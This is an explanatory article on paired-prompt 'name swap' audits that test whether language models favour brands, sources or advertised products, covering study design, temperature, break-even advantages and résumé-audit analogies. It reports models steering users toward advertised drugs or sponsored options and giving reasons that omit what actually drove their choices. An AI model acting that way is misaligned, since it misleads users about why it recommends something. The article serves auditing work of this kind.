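# Paired-prompt audits of brand and topic preferences in language models

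## What a brand preference audit measures

A brand preference audit tests whether a language model recommends some companies' products over others because of their brand names. The auditor sends the model a request for advice, sends it again with one brand name changed, and compares the answers. The two requests are called paired prompts, and the change between them is called a name swap. This is a black-box audit because the auditor sees only prompts and outputs, not the model's weights or training data. The method works equally well for topics and organisations, where the auditor swaps, say, one political party for another.

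### Why anyone runs one

Much of the current interest in these audits comes from advertising. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT to logged-in adults in the United States on its Free plan and its low-cost Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and describes the ads as labelled and visually separate from the answer. OpenAI had made the same commitment three weeks earlier in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), under the heading "answer independence". The company matches each ad to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past interactions with ads. A Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, put the number of countries with ChatGPT ads at 89 in October 2026 and the number of advertisers that had run campaigns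 at more than 100,000. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant Claude free of ads, according to the survey of company policies in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

OpenAI's statement is about how its system produces answers, but outsiders see only the answers. The closest they can come to checking it is a controlled comparison. ConsumerAffairs' *Drug ads can influence AI treatment recommendations, study finds* describes one by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. They gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same patient information and treatment choices, sometimes with a labelled drug ad before the case and sometimes without. Across 33 clinical scenarios and 258,559 responses, the models selected the advertised drug 47.6% of the time with the ad and 35% without it. The ads mostly shifted choices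 between medically acceptable treatments, so a doctor reading any single answer might have found nothing wrong with it. The experiment put the ad in the model's input and did not test ChatGPT's advertising system, so it is evidence of how ads can affect a model's choices, but not of whether OpenAI's claim is true.

Wu and colleagues tested a different commercial pressure, as Portfolio's *Megbízhatunk-e a chatbot ajánlásában, ha közben reklámbevételt termel?* (2026) describes. They set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants with a choice between a cheap flight and a more expensive one that earned the platform a commission, and they worded the platform's interest as a suggestion rather than an order. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated their experiments on twelve models and found that adding thirty tokens to the user's request removed the bias towards sponsored options in every one. This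 is reassuring for users who know what to add, but it also means that a short change of wording in an audit can make a large effect disappear.

A language model can favour certain brands even when no advertiser is involved. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) argues that assistants now mediate between buyers and sellers on such a scale that consistently favouring certain brands can distort a market, whatever the cause. There is some evidence that people act on what a chatbot promotes. In two preregistered experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants, summarised in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people selected randomly sponsored e-books substantially more often when a chatbot actively argued for them than when they were promoted through ordinary search placement.

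### One answer is one draw

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A run is one answer, obtained in a fresh conversation. Because each draw changes the probabilities of later tokens, two runs of the same prompt can result in different brands.

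A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability spreads. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that at temperature T = 1 a model has a 60% chance of opening its recommendation with brand A and a 40% chance of opening it with brand B. If the model's scores stay the same, brand A's chance is about 64% at T = 0.7 and about 55% at T = 2, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

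If a model picks brand A six times in ten and brand B four times in ten at a temperature of 1, an auditor who reads a single answer has a 40% chance of naming the wrong favourite. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers nearly repeatable but hides the size of the preference, because a model that leans 51 to 49 and a model that leans 99 to 1 both give brand A almost every time. Auditors therefore tend to keep the temperature above zero and ask repeatedly. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), an experiment on skincare brands, used a temperature of 0.7 and ran each combination of prompt, model and condition 20 to 30 times. Consumer apps usually hide the temperature setting, so an audit through an app measures the model at whatever temperature the provider has chosen.

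### The effect of the name

Choice share is the proportion of answers in which the model picks or recommends a given brand. A share of 60% alone is not evidence of a preference for the name, because the brand may have been listed first, cost less or better suited the wording of the request. The audit aims to measure the part of the share that the name causes.

Write P(b, x) for the probability that the model picks an option carrying the name b in the context x, where x stands for the order of the options, the wording of the request, the rival options and everything else in the prompt. The effect of carrying name b instead of name a is then

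Δ = average over x of [ P(b, x) − P(a, x) ]

Each term in the square brackets compares results for the same context with only the name changed. Averaging over contexts keeps any single order or phrase from deciding the result. If a model picks brand A over brand B in 80% of runs when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, A's share over both orders is 65% and B's is 35%, a difference of 30 percentage points. An auditor who always listed A first would have reported 80% against 20%, doubling the difference to 60 points.

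An audit should average over features that should not affect the advice. Price and quality should affect it, so the auditor either holds them equal or varies them independently of the name. Gillani and Baig (2026) varied them in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* They showed seven models sets of five invented family doctors, randomizing each doctor's name, place in the list, patient rating, fee, experience and other attributes. The names signalled gender and ethnicity. They also spread the requests over nine phrasings and three personas (descriptions of the patient asking). Because nothing else varied systematically with the name, any systematic difference in choice share between names must come from the names. Gillani and Baig call the result the average marginal component effect, a term from survey research for the change in the probability of being chosen when one attribute changes,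 averaged over the random variation in all the others.

A model choosing at random among five doctors would pick each one 20% of the time. Raising a doctor's rating from 3.9 to 4.7 out of 5 increased the chance of being picked by 31.4 percentage points. A female name increased it by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.2), a small effect compared with the rating's, and one that would be very hard to detect without randomisation. The models tested were six small open-weight models and GPT-4o mini, so the figures illustrate the method better than they represent the leading assistants of late 2026.

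The effect depends on which contexts the auditor averages over. If a brand gains ten points in English and loses ten in Chinese, its average effect across the two languages is zero, and a reader who sees only the average will miss both effects.

### Mentions, tone and "preference"

A count of how often a model mentions a brand is easy to misread, because the answer may mention the brand as the runner-up or as the one to avoid. Counting only recommendations is still ambiguous when the brands are real, because real brands also differ in price, quality record and fame. Gillani and Baig object to earlier audits that asked chatbots to name actual physicians because the physicians' attributes are correlated, so a tally of names cannot separate the effect of a good rating from the effect of the name. Similarly, a tally cannot distinguish an airline that the model lists because its flights run on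 time from one that it lists only because the name is familiar.

Tone, or how a model describes brands, is a separate measurement. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim found in 2024 that language models attached many more positive associations to global brands than to local ones, as Rienecker and colleagues recount. A model could describe two brands equally warmly and still pick the same one every time, and an audit of tone would not detect that preference.

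In this literature, "preference" means that a model's output consistently favors some options over others. The term does not imply that the model wants anything, and it does not specify what causes the pattern. Chu and Hou state that the brand effect in their experiment combines name recognition with everything else a model learned about the brand in training, including its product lines, endorsements and reputation among consumers. A hidden instruction from an advertiser could produce the same measured effect. An auditor cannot determine the cause by asking the model to explain its choices either. In the physician experiment, the models gave a reason for each choice, and at most 0.03% of those reasons mentioned gender or ethnicity, although the names had influenced the choices.

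### Forced choice and open recommendation

In a forced choice the prompt lists the options and the model must pick from them. For example:

> I want to buy a face moisturiser. CeraVe and PureGlow Essence cost the same and both have 4.5 stars out of 5. Which one should I buy? Answer with one name.

CeraVe is a real brand, and PureGlow Essence is one that Chu and Hou invented for their experiment. In an open recommendation the model supplies the names itself, as with this question from the audit by Rienecker and colleagues:

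> Which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights?

A forced choice has a baseline. If names made no difference and everything else were equal, the model would pick each of two options 50% of the time and each of ten options 10% of the time. An open recommendation has no such baseline, because nobody can say what share of answers an airline should get, and its free text has to be converted into a list before counting. But it is closer to the way people ask for advice, and it shows which brands the model mentions at all.

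The two formats can give very different results for the same brand. Chu and Hou asked their three models for the top five sunscreen brands. The American brand EltaMD appeared in every list in English, but in only 0% to 20% of lists in Chinese, depending on the model. They then put each real brand into a forced choice against nine invented ones with identical specifications, and the real brands, including EltaMD, won every valid run in both languages. The difference between formats must be partly because the invented brands were weaker competition than the real ones that compete for a place in an open list.

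Open recommendations produce lists of brands. Auditors usually measure how alike two lists are with Jaccard similarity, the number of brands in both lists divided by the number in either. One answer to the airline question above listed Delta, Alaska, Hawaiian, Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways. Suppose a second answer listed Delta, Alaska, Japan Airlines, Singapore Airlines and Emirates. The lists share three of their seven distinct names, so the similarity is 3/7, or about 0.43. Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0.

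Replacing just one brand in a list of five lowers the score to 4/6, or about 0.67, so small differences between lists have a large effect. The score also ignores order, so a brand can drop from first place to fifth without changing it. A score of 0.43 between two paired prompts is hard to interpret until the auditor knows how much two runs of the same prompt differ.

### From job applications to prompts

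The name swap is older than language models. Economists and sociologists had long used matched applications to study discrimination, and the best-known example is the experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004), which ran in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two actors are exactly alike, and the actors knew what the study was for. Bertrand and Mullainathan instead answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, usually four to an ad, and randomly gave each résumé a distinctively White or distinctively African-American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. Because the names were assigned at random, only they could account for the 3.2-point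 gap.

An employer might infer social class as well as race from the name "Lakisha", so "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" compared callback rates for individual first names with the education of mothers who had given their children those names, and found little relationship. The same concern is harder to rule out with brands, because a brand name is meant to convey information about the product.

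A language model is in several ways easier to audit than an employer. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send one employer the same résumé under two names without risking discovery, so they compared averages across many employers. The number of new job openings each week was the main limit on their sample, and in 83% of cases the employer called nobody back. A model in a fresh conversation has no record of the previous prompt, so an auditor can send it the identical text under both names thousands of times and measure how much that one model favors one name over the other in each cell. Gillani and Baig fixed 3,024 sets of doctors before collecting their main data and gave every model the same sets, so anyone can also repeat the test on a later model.

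Five thousand runs of one prompt are repeated draws from a single distribution, unlike responses from five thousand employers, who each decide separately. The runs show very precisely how the model behaves on that prompt but give little information about how it behaves when the user phrases the request differently. Chu and Hou concede that their repeated calls were not fully independent. They checked their results by resampling whole blocks of answers that shared a model, a product type and a language, and the main effects held up.

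## Swapping the brand name while holding the rest fixed

If two prompts differ only in the brand name, and the answers differ by more than chance would produce, then the name caused the difference. A careful design can establish this. Readers of an audit often also conclude that the model favours the brand unduly, which is harder to show because there can be good reasons for a model to treat two names differently.

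Software can confirm that two prompts match character for character outside the name, but the conditions around the prompt need more attention. If an auditor sends every brand A prompt on Monday and every brand B prompt on Thursday, the provider may have updated the model in between. A consumer app may also feed details of earlier chats into new ones. The auditor can deal with both problems by sending the two versions in random order and switching memory off.

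The auditor can measure how much the answers vary by chance with a placebo pair, which consists of two batches of runs that use the same name. The auditor compares them as if the name had changed. Suppose the model picks brand A in 58% of the first batch and 64% of the second. A six-point difference between brand A and brand B would then be little evidence of a preference. A placebo pair also exposes faults in the auditor's software, such as a script that drops more answers from one batch than from the other.

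### What else changes with the name

An auditor who has taken these precautions can say that the name caused the difference. But a brand name also conveys information about the product, much of it true.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied the same problem in experiments on people. Political scientists often change one detail of an invented scenario and compare respondents' answers. Two versions of the scenario are information equivalent if the change leaves respondents' beliefs about its other relevant features alone. For brands, write B(n) for everything a model infers about a product's other features when the prompt carries the name n. Swapping name a for name b is information equivalent if

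B(a) = B(b)

If the two sides differ, the swap measures the effect of the name mixed with the effect of whatever the model inferred from it.

People readily infer unstated features of a thing from a stated one. In 2015 Dafoe and colleagues gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons, and randomly described the country as a democracy or not a democracy. They then asked about the country's region, wealth, religion, oil reserves and six other background features. Among people who read the basic version of the story, the two groups gave different answers on all ten features, always in the direction that real-world correlations would suggest. A language model learns from text that contains the same correlations, so a brand name probably affects its inferences in a similar way.

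Asking respondents to treat the scenario as a general one did not help. Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those features and closely related ones, but left large differences on region, wealth and religion. A story in which luck decided the country's form of government worked best. In it, a gunman shoots at the president of a fragile democracy, which becomes a dictatorship if the president dies and stays a democracy if the president survives. Respondents could infer little else about the country from whether the president survived, so the two groups imagined much more similar countries.

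Dafoe and colleagues also ran a test with personal names, in which respondents read about a welfare applicant called, for example, Emily or Latoya. Adding an assessment of her quality as a worker brought respondents' assumptions about the two closer together on most points, including work experience and criminal record, but they still differed on whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. Specifications in a brand audit likewise settle only the details they cover.

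Specifications can also distort the comparison when they are implausible for one of the brands. If a prompt offers a Rolex watch for £40, a sensible answer is that the watch is probably fake. An auditor who compares that answer with the one for a Casio at the same price will record a bias against Rolex. Auditors can avoid this by using only prices and features that a buyer could believe under either name, which rules out some pairs of brands.

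Some brand names have other meanings. Dove is a brand of soap and a separate brand of chocolate, and Delta is an airline, a maker of taps and a Greek letter. A long prompt about flights makes it fairly clear that Delta means the airline, but in a short prompt, swapping the name may also change which subject the model responds to.

Web search is a larger complication, because changing the name also changes which documents the model retrieves, so the two answers rest on different reviews, prices and news stories. An auditor who wants to know how a product treats brands in everyday use should leave search on and report the combined effect. To isolate the effect of the name, the auditor has to switch search off, or paste the same documents into both prompts and change only the name in them.

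### Whether an identity can change alone

Kohler-Hausmann (2019) raises a more basic objection in the debate about racial discrimination. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* argues that audit studies do not measure the effect of race alone "because there is no such thing to measure". On her account, race is a system of social meanings built up over centuries, and it changes what everything else on a résumé means. An employer may read a high school diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé because segregation and neglect left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools. Matching credentials on paper then does not make two applicants alike in everything but race. Similarly, she argues, nobody could turn Germany into Uruguay and leave everything else about it unchanged.

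Brands can work the same way. A £900 price tag looks like a bargain on a luxury house's handbag but like a mistake on a supermarket's. Customers buying luxury goods pay partly for the name, so a handbag with a different name is arguably a different product.

Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, replies that a name swap changes a signal of identity and does not need to change the identity itself. Someone who wants to know whether authenticity raises a painting's price cannot turn a forgery into an original, but they can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Weinberger says Kohler-Hausmann conflates whether people are treated differently with why such treatment is wrong. He agrees that the second question needs social and moral argument, but thinks a controlled comparison can answer the first.

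Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, defend the causal reading in another way. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, it is correct to say both that crimson caused the peck and that red did, because the two descriptions apply at different levels of detail. Changing an object from red to blue always changes its exact shade too, but red still counts as a cause as long as every shade of red has the same effect on the bird. Mossé and colleagues treat race as a similar high-level description, with names, schooling and much else as the lower-level details. Researchers still have to decide which of those details belong to race and defend the choice.

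For brands, I think the replies are enough to support the causal claim, because the auditor changed a string of text and the answers changed. Kohler-Hausmann's objection is stronger against the word "unduly". She argues that people accept audit studies as evidence of discrimination because they already agree that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment. There is no such agreement about brands, and many shoppers would want an adviser to consider a company's reputation. An auditor who alleges favouritism therefore has to say which information the model should have ignored, and why.

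### A worked example with two vacuum cleaners

Suppose Maker A recalled one of its cordless vacuum cleaners last year because the battery could catch fire, and Maker B has never recalled anything. The auditor sends this prompt with the makers' real names in place of A and B:

> I need a cordless vacuum cleaner for a small flat. The Maker A and the Maker B both cost £250, run for 50 minutes and have 4.5 stars out of 5. Which one should I buy? Answer with one name.

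The auditor lists each maker first in half of the runs and then tries several variations. The percentages below are invented for illustration.

| Version of the prompt | Runs in which the model picks the recalled maker |
|---|---|
| Real names, identical specifications | 20% |
| The same, plus "Neither of these models has been recalled" | 40% |
| The same as the first, plus "One factory builds both to the same design" | 48% |
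| Two invented names, with the recall described for one of them | 22% |
| "Cleaner 1" and "Cleaner 2", with no recall mentioned | 50% |

In the first version, the name caused the gap of 60 percentage points between the makers. The unbranded version, with "Cleaner 1" and "Cleaner 2", shows that nothing else in the prompt favours either option. It is the simplest of these controls, and an auditor can add it to almost any name swap.

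Invented names have no history, so the auditor can attach one fact to them at a time. Here the recall alone lowers a maker's share to 22%, nearly as low as the real name does, which suggests that the recall explains most of the original gap. But invented names are not neutral, because a model may infer that a company it has no record of is small or new, and the sound of a name can suggest a country or a price range. Chu and Hou's experiment, in which real skincare brands beat invented ones, therefore cannot show whether the model favors famous names or is reasonably cautious about unknown ones.

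Telling the model that neither cleaner has been recalled reduces the gap from 60 points to 20. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) describes the general method of supplying or withholding information that might explain an effect and comparing the results. The effect that remains when the information is fixed is called the controlled direct effect, which here is 20 points. This remaining gap could still be reasonable, because a maker that has shipped one dangerous battery may be more likely to ship another, even if this cleaner has not been recalled.

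The sentence about the factory goes further because the name no longer gives any information about the hardware, much as the gunman's aim meant that democracy gave no information about the country. With that sentence added, the recalled maker's share rises to 48%. If a placebo pair shows that two batches of the same prompt can differ by five points, the auditor cannot distinguish 48% from an even split. The model's apparent dislike of Maker A was caution about a fire risk, which a customer would probably welcome.

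If the share had stayed at 20% after the prompt said the cleaners were the same, the auditor would have a much better case, because the model would be avoiding a name after the prompt had removed the main reason to avoid it. The auditor would still need to check that the model had processed the added sentence, for instance by asking in a separate run whether the two cleaners differ. The auditor would also need to check that the model was not basing its choice on possible differences in warranty or customer service.

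To support a claim about recalled makers in general, the auditor needs more than one pair of makers, say five with a recall and five without. If all five recalled makers lose a similar share, the recall is a plausible explanation. If only Maker A does, the cause is probably something particular to Maker A. Mossé and colleagues set the same condition in their bird example, where a statement about red holds only if the different shades of red have much the same effect.

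These percentages don't measure how much worse the model rates Maker A. The two cleaners match on everything else in the prompt, so even a slightly lower rating of one battery can decide the choice.

### Global and local brands in 2024

*Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), an early study, shows why the unbranded version matters. They tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models on shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics, using 8,728 test items and global and local brands from 15 countries. In one task, the model completed a sentence about a brand with a positive, negative or neutral word, such as "fashionable", "unfashionable" or "alright". In the other, it received the word and chose the brand.

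Kendall's tau measures the association on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association. All four models linked global brands with the better words in both halves of the design. For GPT-4o, tau was 0.185 when the model chose the word and 0.423 when it chose the brand. The weakest result was 0.037, for Gemma 7B choosing the brand.

However, the prompts changed the label and the mention of a country along with the name, as in "Nike (a global brand)" and "Jmofs (a local brand in Nigeria)". Kamruzzaman and colleagues also ran a version without names, using only "the global brand" or "the local brand", to check whether the models were simply unfamiliar with the local names. The association was stronger without names in seven of eight comparisons. When GPT-4o chose the word, for example, tau rose from 0.143 with names to 0.394 without them. The words "global" and "local" were therefore enough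 to produce the pattern, and the study is better evidence about those two categories than about any brand.

Two more experiments used categories instead of brand names. When the user gave a home country and said that a local and a global brand cost the same, GPT-4o recommended the local brand 75% of the time, although for electronics it chose the global one 98% of the time. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B also mostly chose local brands, while Gemma 7B mostly chose global ones. When the user wanted gifts for one friend in a rich country and one in a poor country, GPT-4o suggested a luxury brand 99% of the time for the first friend and 2% of the time for the second. The associations in the first experiment are a poor guide to what these models recommend, because a general preference for global brands would not predict the local choices.

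### Latent source preferences in 2026

In *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) asked whether models select information because of the publisher, journal or shop it comes from, a tendency they call a latent source preference. They tested 12 models from six providers, including GPT-4.1 Mini and several small open-weight models, but none of the leading models of late 2026. The sources included news outlets from the United States, Europe and China, the top ten publication venues in each of five research fields, and 70 shopping platforms.

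In the direct test, the model simply said which of two sources was better. In the indirect test, it chose between two items with equivalent content and different source labels, for example the news story with higher journalistic standards. Khan and colleagues controlled for the order of the options, compared every source with every other equally often, and scored each source s by

P(s) = comparisons that s won / all comparisons that included s

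They set the temperature to zero, so a score of 80% does not mean the model would pick that source in 80% of repeated runs of one prompt.

The research pairs controlled for content more strictly than the news pairs. For research papers, ChatGPT wrote two paraphrases of the same title and abstract, so no comparison was between human and machine prose. For news, a model generated two articles on the same topic with different headlines and text, so a model under test could have preferred one for its writing.

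The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly. Khan and colleagues suggest that shared training data from the web may explain this similarity. Later training also matters, because two models built from the same Llama base had markedly different preferences. The direct and indirect rankings agreed closely for some models and sources and poorly for others, so asking a model which source it prefers is not a reliable substitute for observing its choices.

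The preferences also depended heavily on context. When the task was to recommend seminar readings, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons on health and medical papers but 19% on computer vision papers. The American electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of the time on electronics and 51% on groceries. These effects of a name are large, but they look sensible, since a medical journal's name is a reason to trust a medical paper but not one on computer vision. An audit that tested Best Buy in only one of these categories would have found either a very strong preference or almost none, depending on the category.

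Khan and colleagues then used real news articles about 3,855 events. For each event, they took three articles from the news aggregator AllSides, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, and asked the models to choose one. They ran the task with the sources hidden as an unbranded baseline, with the sources shown, and with the labels swapped between articles to separate the effect of an outlet's name from that of its writing. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets when the names were shown, and continued to do so when those names were placed above articles from right-leaning outlets. Part of the apparent political preference for certain articles was therefore a preference for certain publishers.

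Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Instructions worked better when they told the models what to look for. In a separate task with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when the prompt asked it to prioritise price.

Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are desirable and did not establish their origin. They tested one simple explanation, that models favour outlets whose names often appear near the phrase "journalistic standards" in training text. Counts from ten training datasets did not match the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks.

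The best evidence of an unreasonable effect comes from changes of wording that should convey the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used its full name, but in only 53% when the prompt used its X handle. The model could have failed to recognise the handle, or it could rate social media posts lower. Models also often treated an outlet differently depending on whether its age was given in years or as a founding year, which is harder to justify because both convey the same fact.

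## How strong a brand preference is

A name swap can show that a brand name changes a model's choice, but how often the model picks that brand does not show how strong the preference is. Suppose a model picks the same one of two equally priced vacuum cleaners in every run. The name may only break ties, so that the model would switch if the rival were a few pounds cheaper. Or the preference may be strong enough that the model would keep recommending the cleaner even if the rival were cheaper and had better reviews. This stronger preference leaves buyers worse off, while one that only breaks ties does buyers little harm, although it can shut new companies out of a market.

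### The break-even advantage

An auditor can measure how strong a preference is by giving the rival brand a growing advantage in price, rating or number of reviews until the model picks each brand half the time. The advantage at that point is called the break-even advantage.

A simple model of choice shows what it measures. Let b be the pull of the name, d the rival's advantage and s the weight that the language model gives to each unit of that advantage. The probability of picking the favoured brand is

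P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b − s·d)))

and it reaches 50% when d = b / s. At equal prices, a brand with b = 4 wins 98% of runs and a brand with b = 8 wins 99.97%, so an auditor with 100 runs could hardly tell them apart. If each percentage point of discount has a weight of 0.5, however, a rival needs a discount of 8% to draw level with the first brand and 16% to draw level with the second.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, found such gaps with marketing phrases. They showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price in steps from 0% to 26% above its rival's. With GPT-4o choosing headphones, six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of runs at equal prices, but their break-even premiums ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Wording that won more often at equal prices could even lose its lead at a smaller premium. "Only a few left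 in stock" won 95% of the time at equal prices but lost its lead at a premium of 1.6%. A claim that 9 out of 10 buyers keep the product, set against a rival that 1 out of 10 buyers returns, won only 72% of the time at equal prices but held its lead up to a premium of 22.3%. The simple curve above cannot produce such a reversal within one model, so reading the crossing point from the data is safer than fitting a curve.

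A large break-even figure can also mean that price has little effect on the model's choices, because s is in the denominator. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, Amazon's Nova Micro picked it 44% of the time. For the strongest sales claims, Buecheler and colleagues raised the premium to 110% without finding this model's break-even point. They therefore recommend also running the price test without any added sentence. A brand audit likewise needs a price test with the brand names removed.

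### Known skincare brands against invented ones

Chu and Hou applied the break-even method to brands, testing GPT-4o mini (July 2024), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash (both from the winter of 2025–26). All three companies have since released newer models. Every prompt described the same user, a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin.

The first experiment forced a choice between a known brand and nine invented ones. All ten products had 4.5 stars, 5,000 reviews, the same price and the same active ingredients. The known brand won all 670 valid runs. Because this is the highest possible score, it cannot show whether the preference was slight or overwhelming.

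The second experiment put one known brand against one invented brand and gave each either good or bad specifications. The table shows how often the known brand won across 2,769 valid runs.

| | Invented brand good | Invented brand bad |
|---|---|---|
| Known brand good | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Known brand bad | 3.0% | 96.7% |

When the known brand had the worse specifications, it won only 1.7% to 4.6% of runs, depending on the type of product. Chu and Hou read all 21 answers in which it won and found that none mentioned a product feature that wasn't in the prompt. The models could still have drawn on what they had learned about the brand without saying so.

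A third experiment, with 9,220 valid runs, increased the invented brand's advantage in four steps, one attribute at a time. The percentages below show how often the invented brand won.

| Attribute | No advantage | Smallest step | Largest step | Estimated break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 6.0% | 64.3% | 75.1% | 0.075 stars |
| Price | 3.6% | 66.8% | 81.5% | 7.3% discount |
| Reviews | 4.2% | 79.7% | 89.0% | 1.6 times as many |

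Most of the change came at the first step, which suggests that the name mattered mainly when ratings were equal. Chu and Hou did not test an advantage of 0.075 stars. They estimated that figure by drawing a straight line between the results for equal ratings and for an advantage of 0.1 stars, then finding where it crossed 50%. The true crossing could be anywhere between those two points. This hardly matters to a shopper, since shops usually show ratings to one decimal place, but it makes 0.075 a poor figure for comparing brands.

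The average also combines very different results from the three models. With an advantage of 0.1 stars, the invented brand won 92% of runs with GPT-4o mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Claude's figure never rose above 42.5% at any rating advantage tested, so it had no break-even point on ratings. If the other two started near the pooled 6%, the same straight-line method puts their break-even points at about 0.05 and 0.06 stars, both below the published 0.075.

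Claude seems to have dropped the known brand when its specifications as a whole were worse, but often kept it when only its rating was lower. In the second experiment, 21 answers favoured a worse known brand. Even if all of them came from Claude, they would make up only about 9% of its runs in that condition.

Further experiments tested whether advertising copy could have the same effect as a real advantage. An invented brand that claimed support from dermatologists and a clinical trial beat the known brand in 73.3% of runs with identical specifications. In a list of ten brands, one such claim cut the known brand's share from 100% to 19.8%. When all nine invented brands made the claim, the known brand's share recovered to 93.8%. This recovery is good evidence that the models use familiarity to break ties, because they returned to the known brand once the claim no longer distinguished the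 invented brands from one another.

Chu and Hou value the claim at 0.17 stars or a 15.3% discount, the rating or price advantage that produced the same 73.3% in the third experiment. Buecheler and colleagues object that this compares separate experiments and relies on interpolation between five price levels. The first objection doesn't apply to the brand results, where the name and the discount competed in the same prompt, but the second does.

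### What a variance share of 1.2% means

In a fourth experiment, Chu and Hou asked the models to rank ten products, with 1 as the best rank. Across 14,395 valid runs, they varied a product's brand, the quality of its specifications and its place in the list. They report that specifications explained 82.4% of the variance in rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Brand could still matter, because the average ranks show that its effect depended on the specifications.

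| | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known brand | 1.00 | 1.50 | 9.61 |
| Invented brand | 1.00 | 5.62 | 9.98 |

With medium specifications, a known brand ranked about four places higher than an unknown one. With high specifications, the name made no difference because both kinds of brand ranked first.

A variance share is the variation that follows one factor divided by the total variation, so it depends on how the experimenter set each factor. For a factor with two values, the numerator is

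p · (1 − p) · gap²

where p is the fraction of observations with one of the values and the gap is the difference between the two averages. The gap between known and invented brands, averaged over the three quality levels, is 1.5 places. The published ranks reproduce the published shares closely if known brands made up a tenth of the observations, as they would with one real name in every ten. In that case p(1 − p) is 0.09. With equal numbers of known and invented brands it would be 0.25, and the brand's share would be about 3%, although the models would be behaving in exactly the same way.

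The range of specifications matters even more. Specifications explain much of the variance in rank when products run from clearly good to clearly bad, but would explain none if they were identical. On a real shopping page, where the leading products often have similar ratings, the brand's share of the variance could be much larger than 1.2%. Break-even advantages and average gaps in rank are easier to apply to other settings because they do not depend on how many known brands the experimenter included.

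### Preference for the known or avoidance of the unknown

The known brands may have won only because the models avoid unfamiliar names. To make the contrast between known and invented names as sharp as possible, Chu and Hou removed any invented name that returned more than 100 Google results or that a model linked to specific product knowledge.

They answer the objection by repeating the experiment on USB-C cables, with Anker as the known brand, and AA batteries, with Duracell. Both brands won every valid run when specifications were identical. They argue that if the models were penalising unknown names, an invented brand should need a large advantage to win, but the break-even point was only 0.13 stars for cables and 0.07 for batteries. They also argue that a general penalty should affect every category equally, but with the smallest rating advantage, invented names beat Anker in 43.4% of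 runs and Duracell in 67.3%.

The low break-even point rules out a flat refusal to recommend unknown names, but not mild caution about them. The test measures only how much more the model favors the known name than the unknown one, so a small bonus for Duracell would produce the same results as a small penalty for an invented battery brand.

The comparison between Anker and Duracell is also weaker evidence than it seems that Anker has the stronger name. A stronger name should have made Anker harder to beat on every attribute. But when the invented brand had more reviews instead of a higher rating, it beat Anker almost as often as Duracell (75.7% and 78.2% of runs). The models may have given ratings and prices less weight for cables than for batteries. The two categories also used different invented names.

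A better test would pair famous brands with each other, such as Duracell with Energizer, and with real brands that few people know. If a model chose evenly between the famous brands but picked each of them more often than the obscure ones, recognition would explain its choices better than a preference for a particular company.

### Products that match at only one level

Economists raised a related problem with audits of employers. Heckman and Siegelman showed in 1993 that sending employers matched applicants can produce spurious evidence of discrimination, in either direction, if the qualities employers cannot observe vary more in one group than in the other. Neumark takes up this criticism in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*.

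Suppose an employer hires anyone whose true ability is above a fixed bar. Two groups have the same average ability for a given résumé, but the spread around that average is twice as large in group B as in group A. If the researcher writes weak résumés, with an average ability one unit below the bar, and the spread in group A is one unit, normal distributions give these results:

| Résumés in the study | Group A above the bar | Group B above the bar |
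|---|---|---|
| Weak, one unit below the bar | 16% | 31% |
| Strong, one unit above the bar | 84% | 69% |

The employer applies the same hiring standard to everyone, but an audit would show discrimination against group A if it used weak résumés and against group B if it used strong ones.

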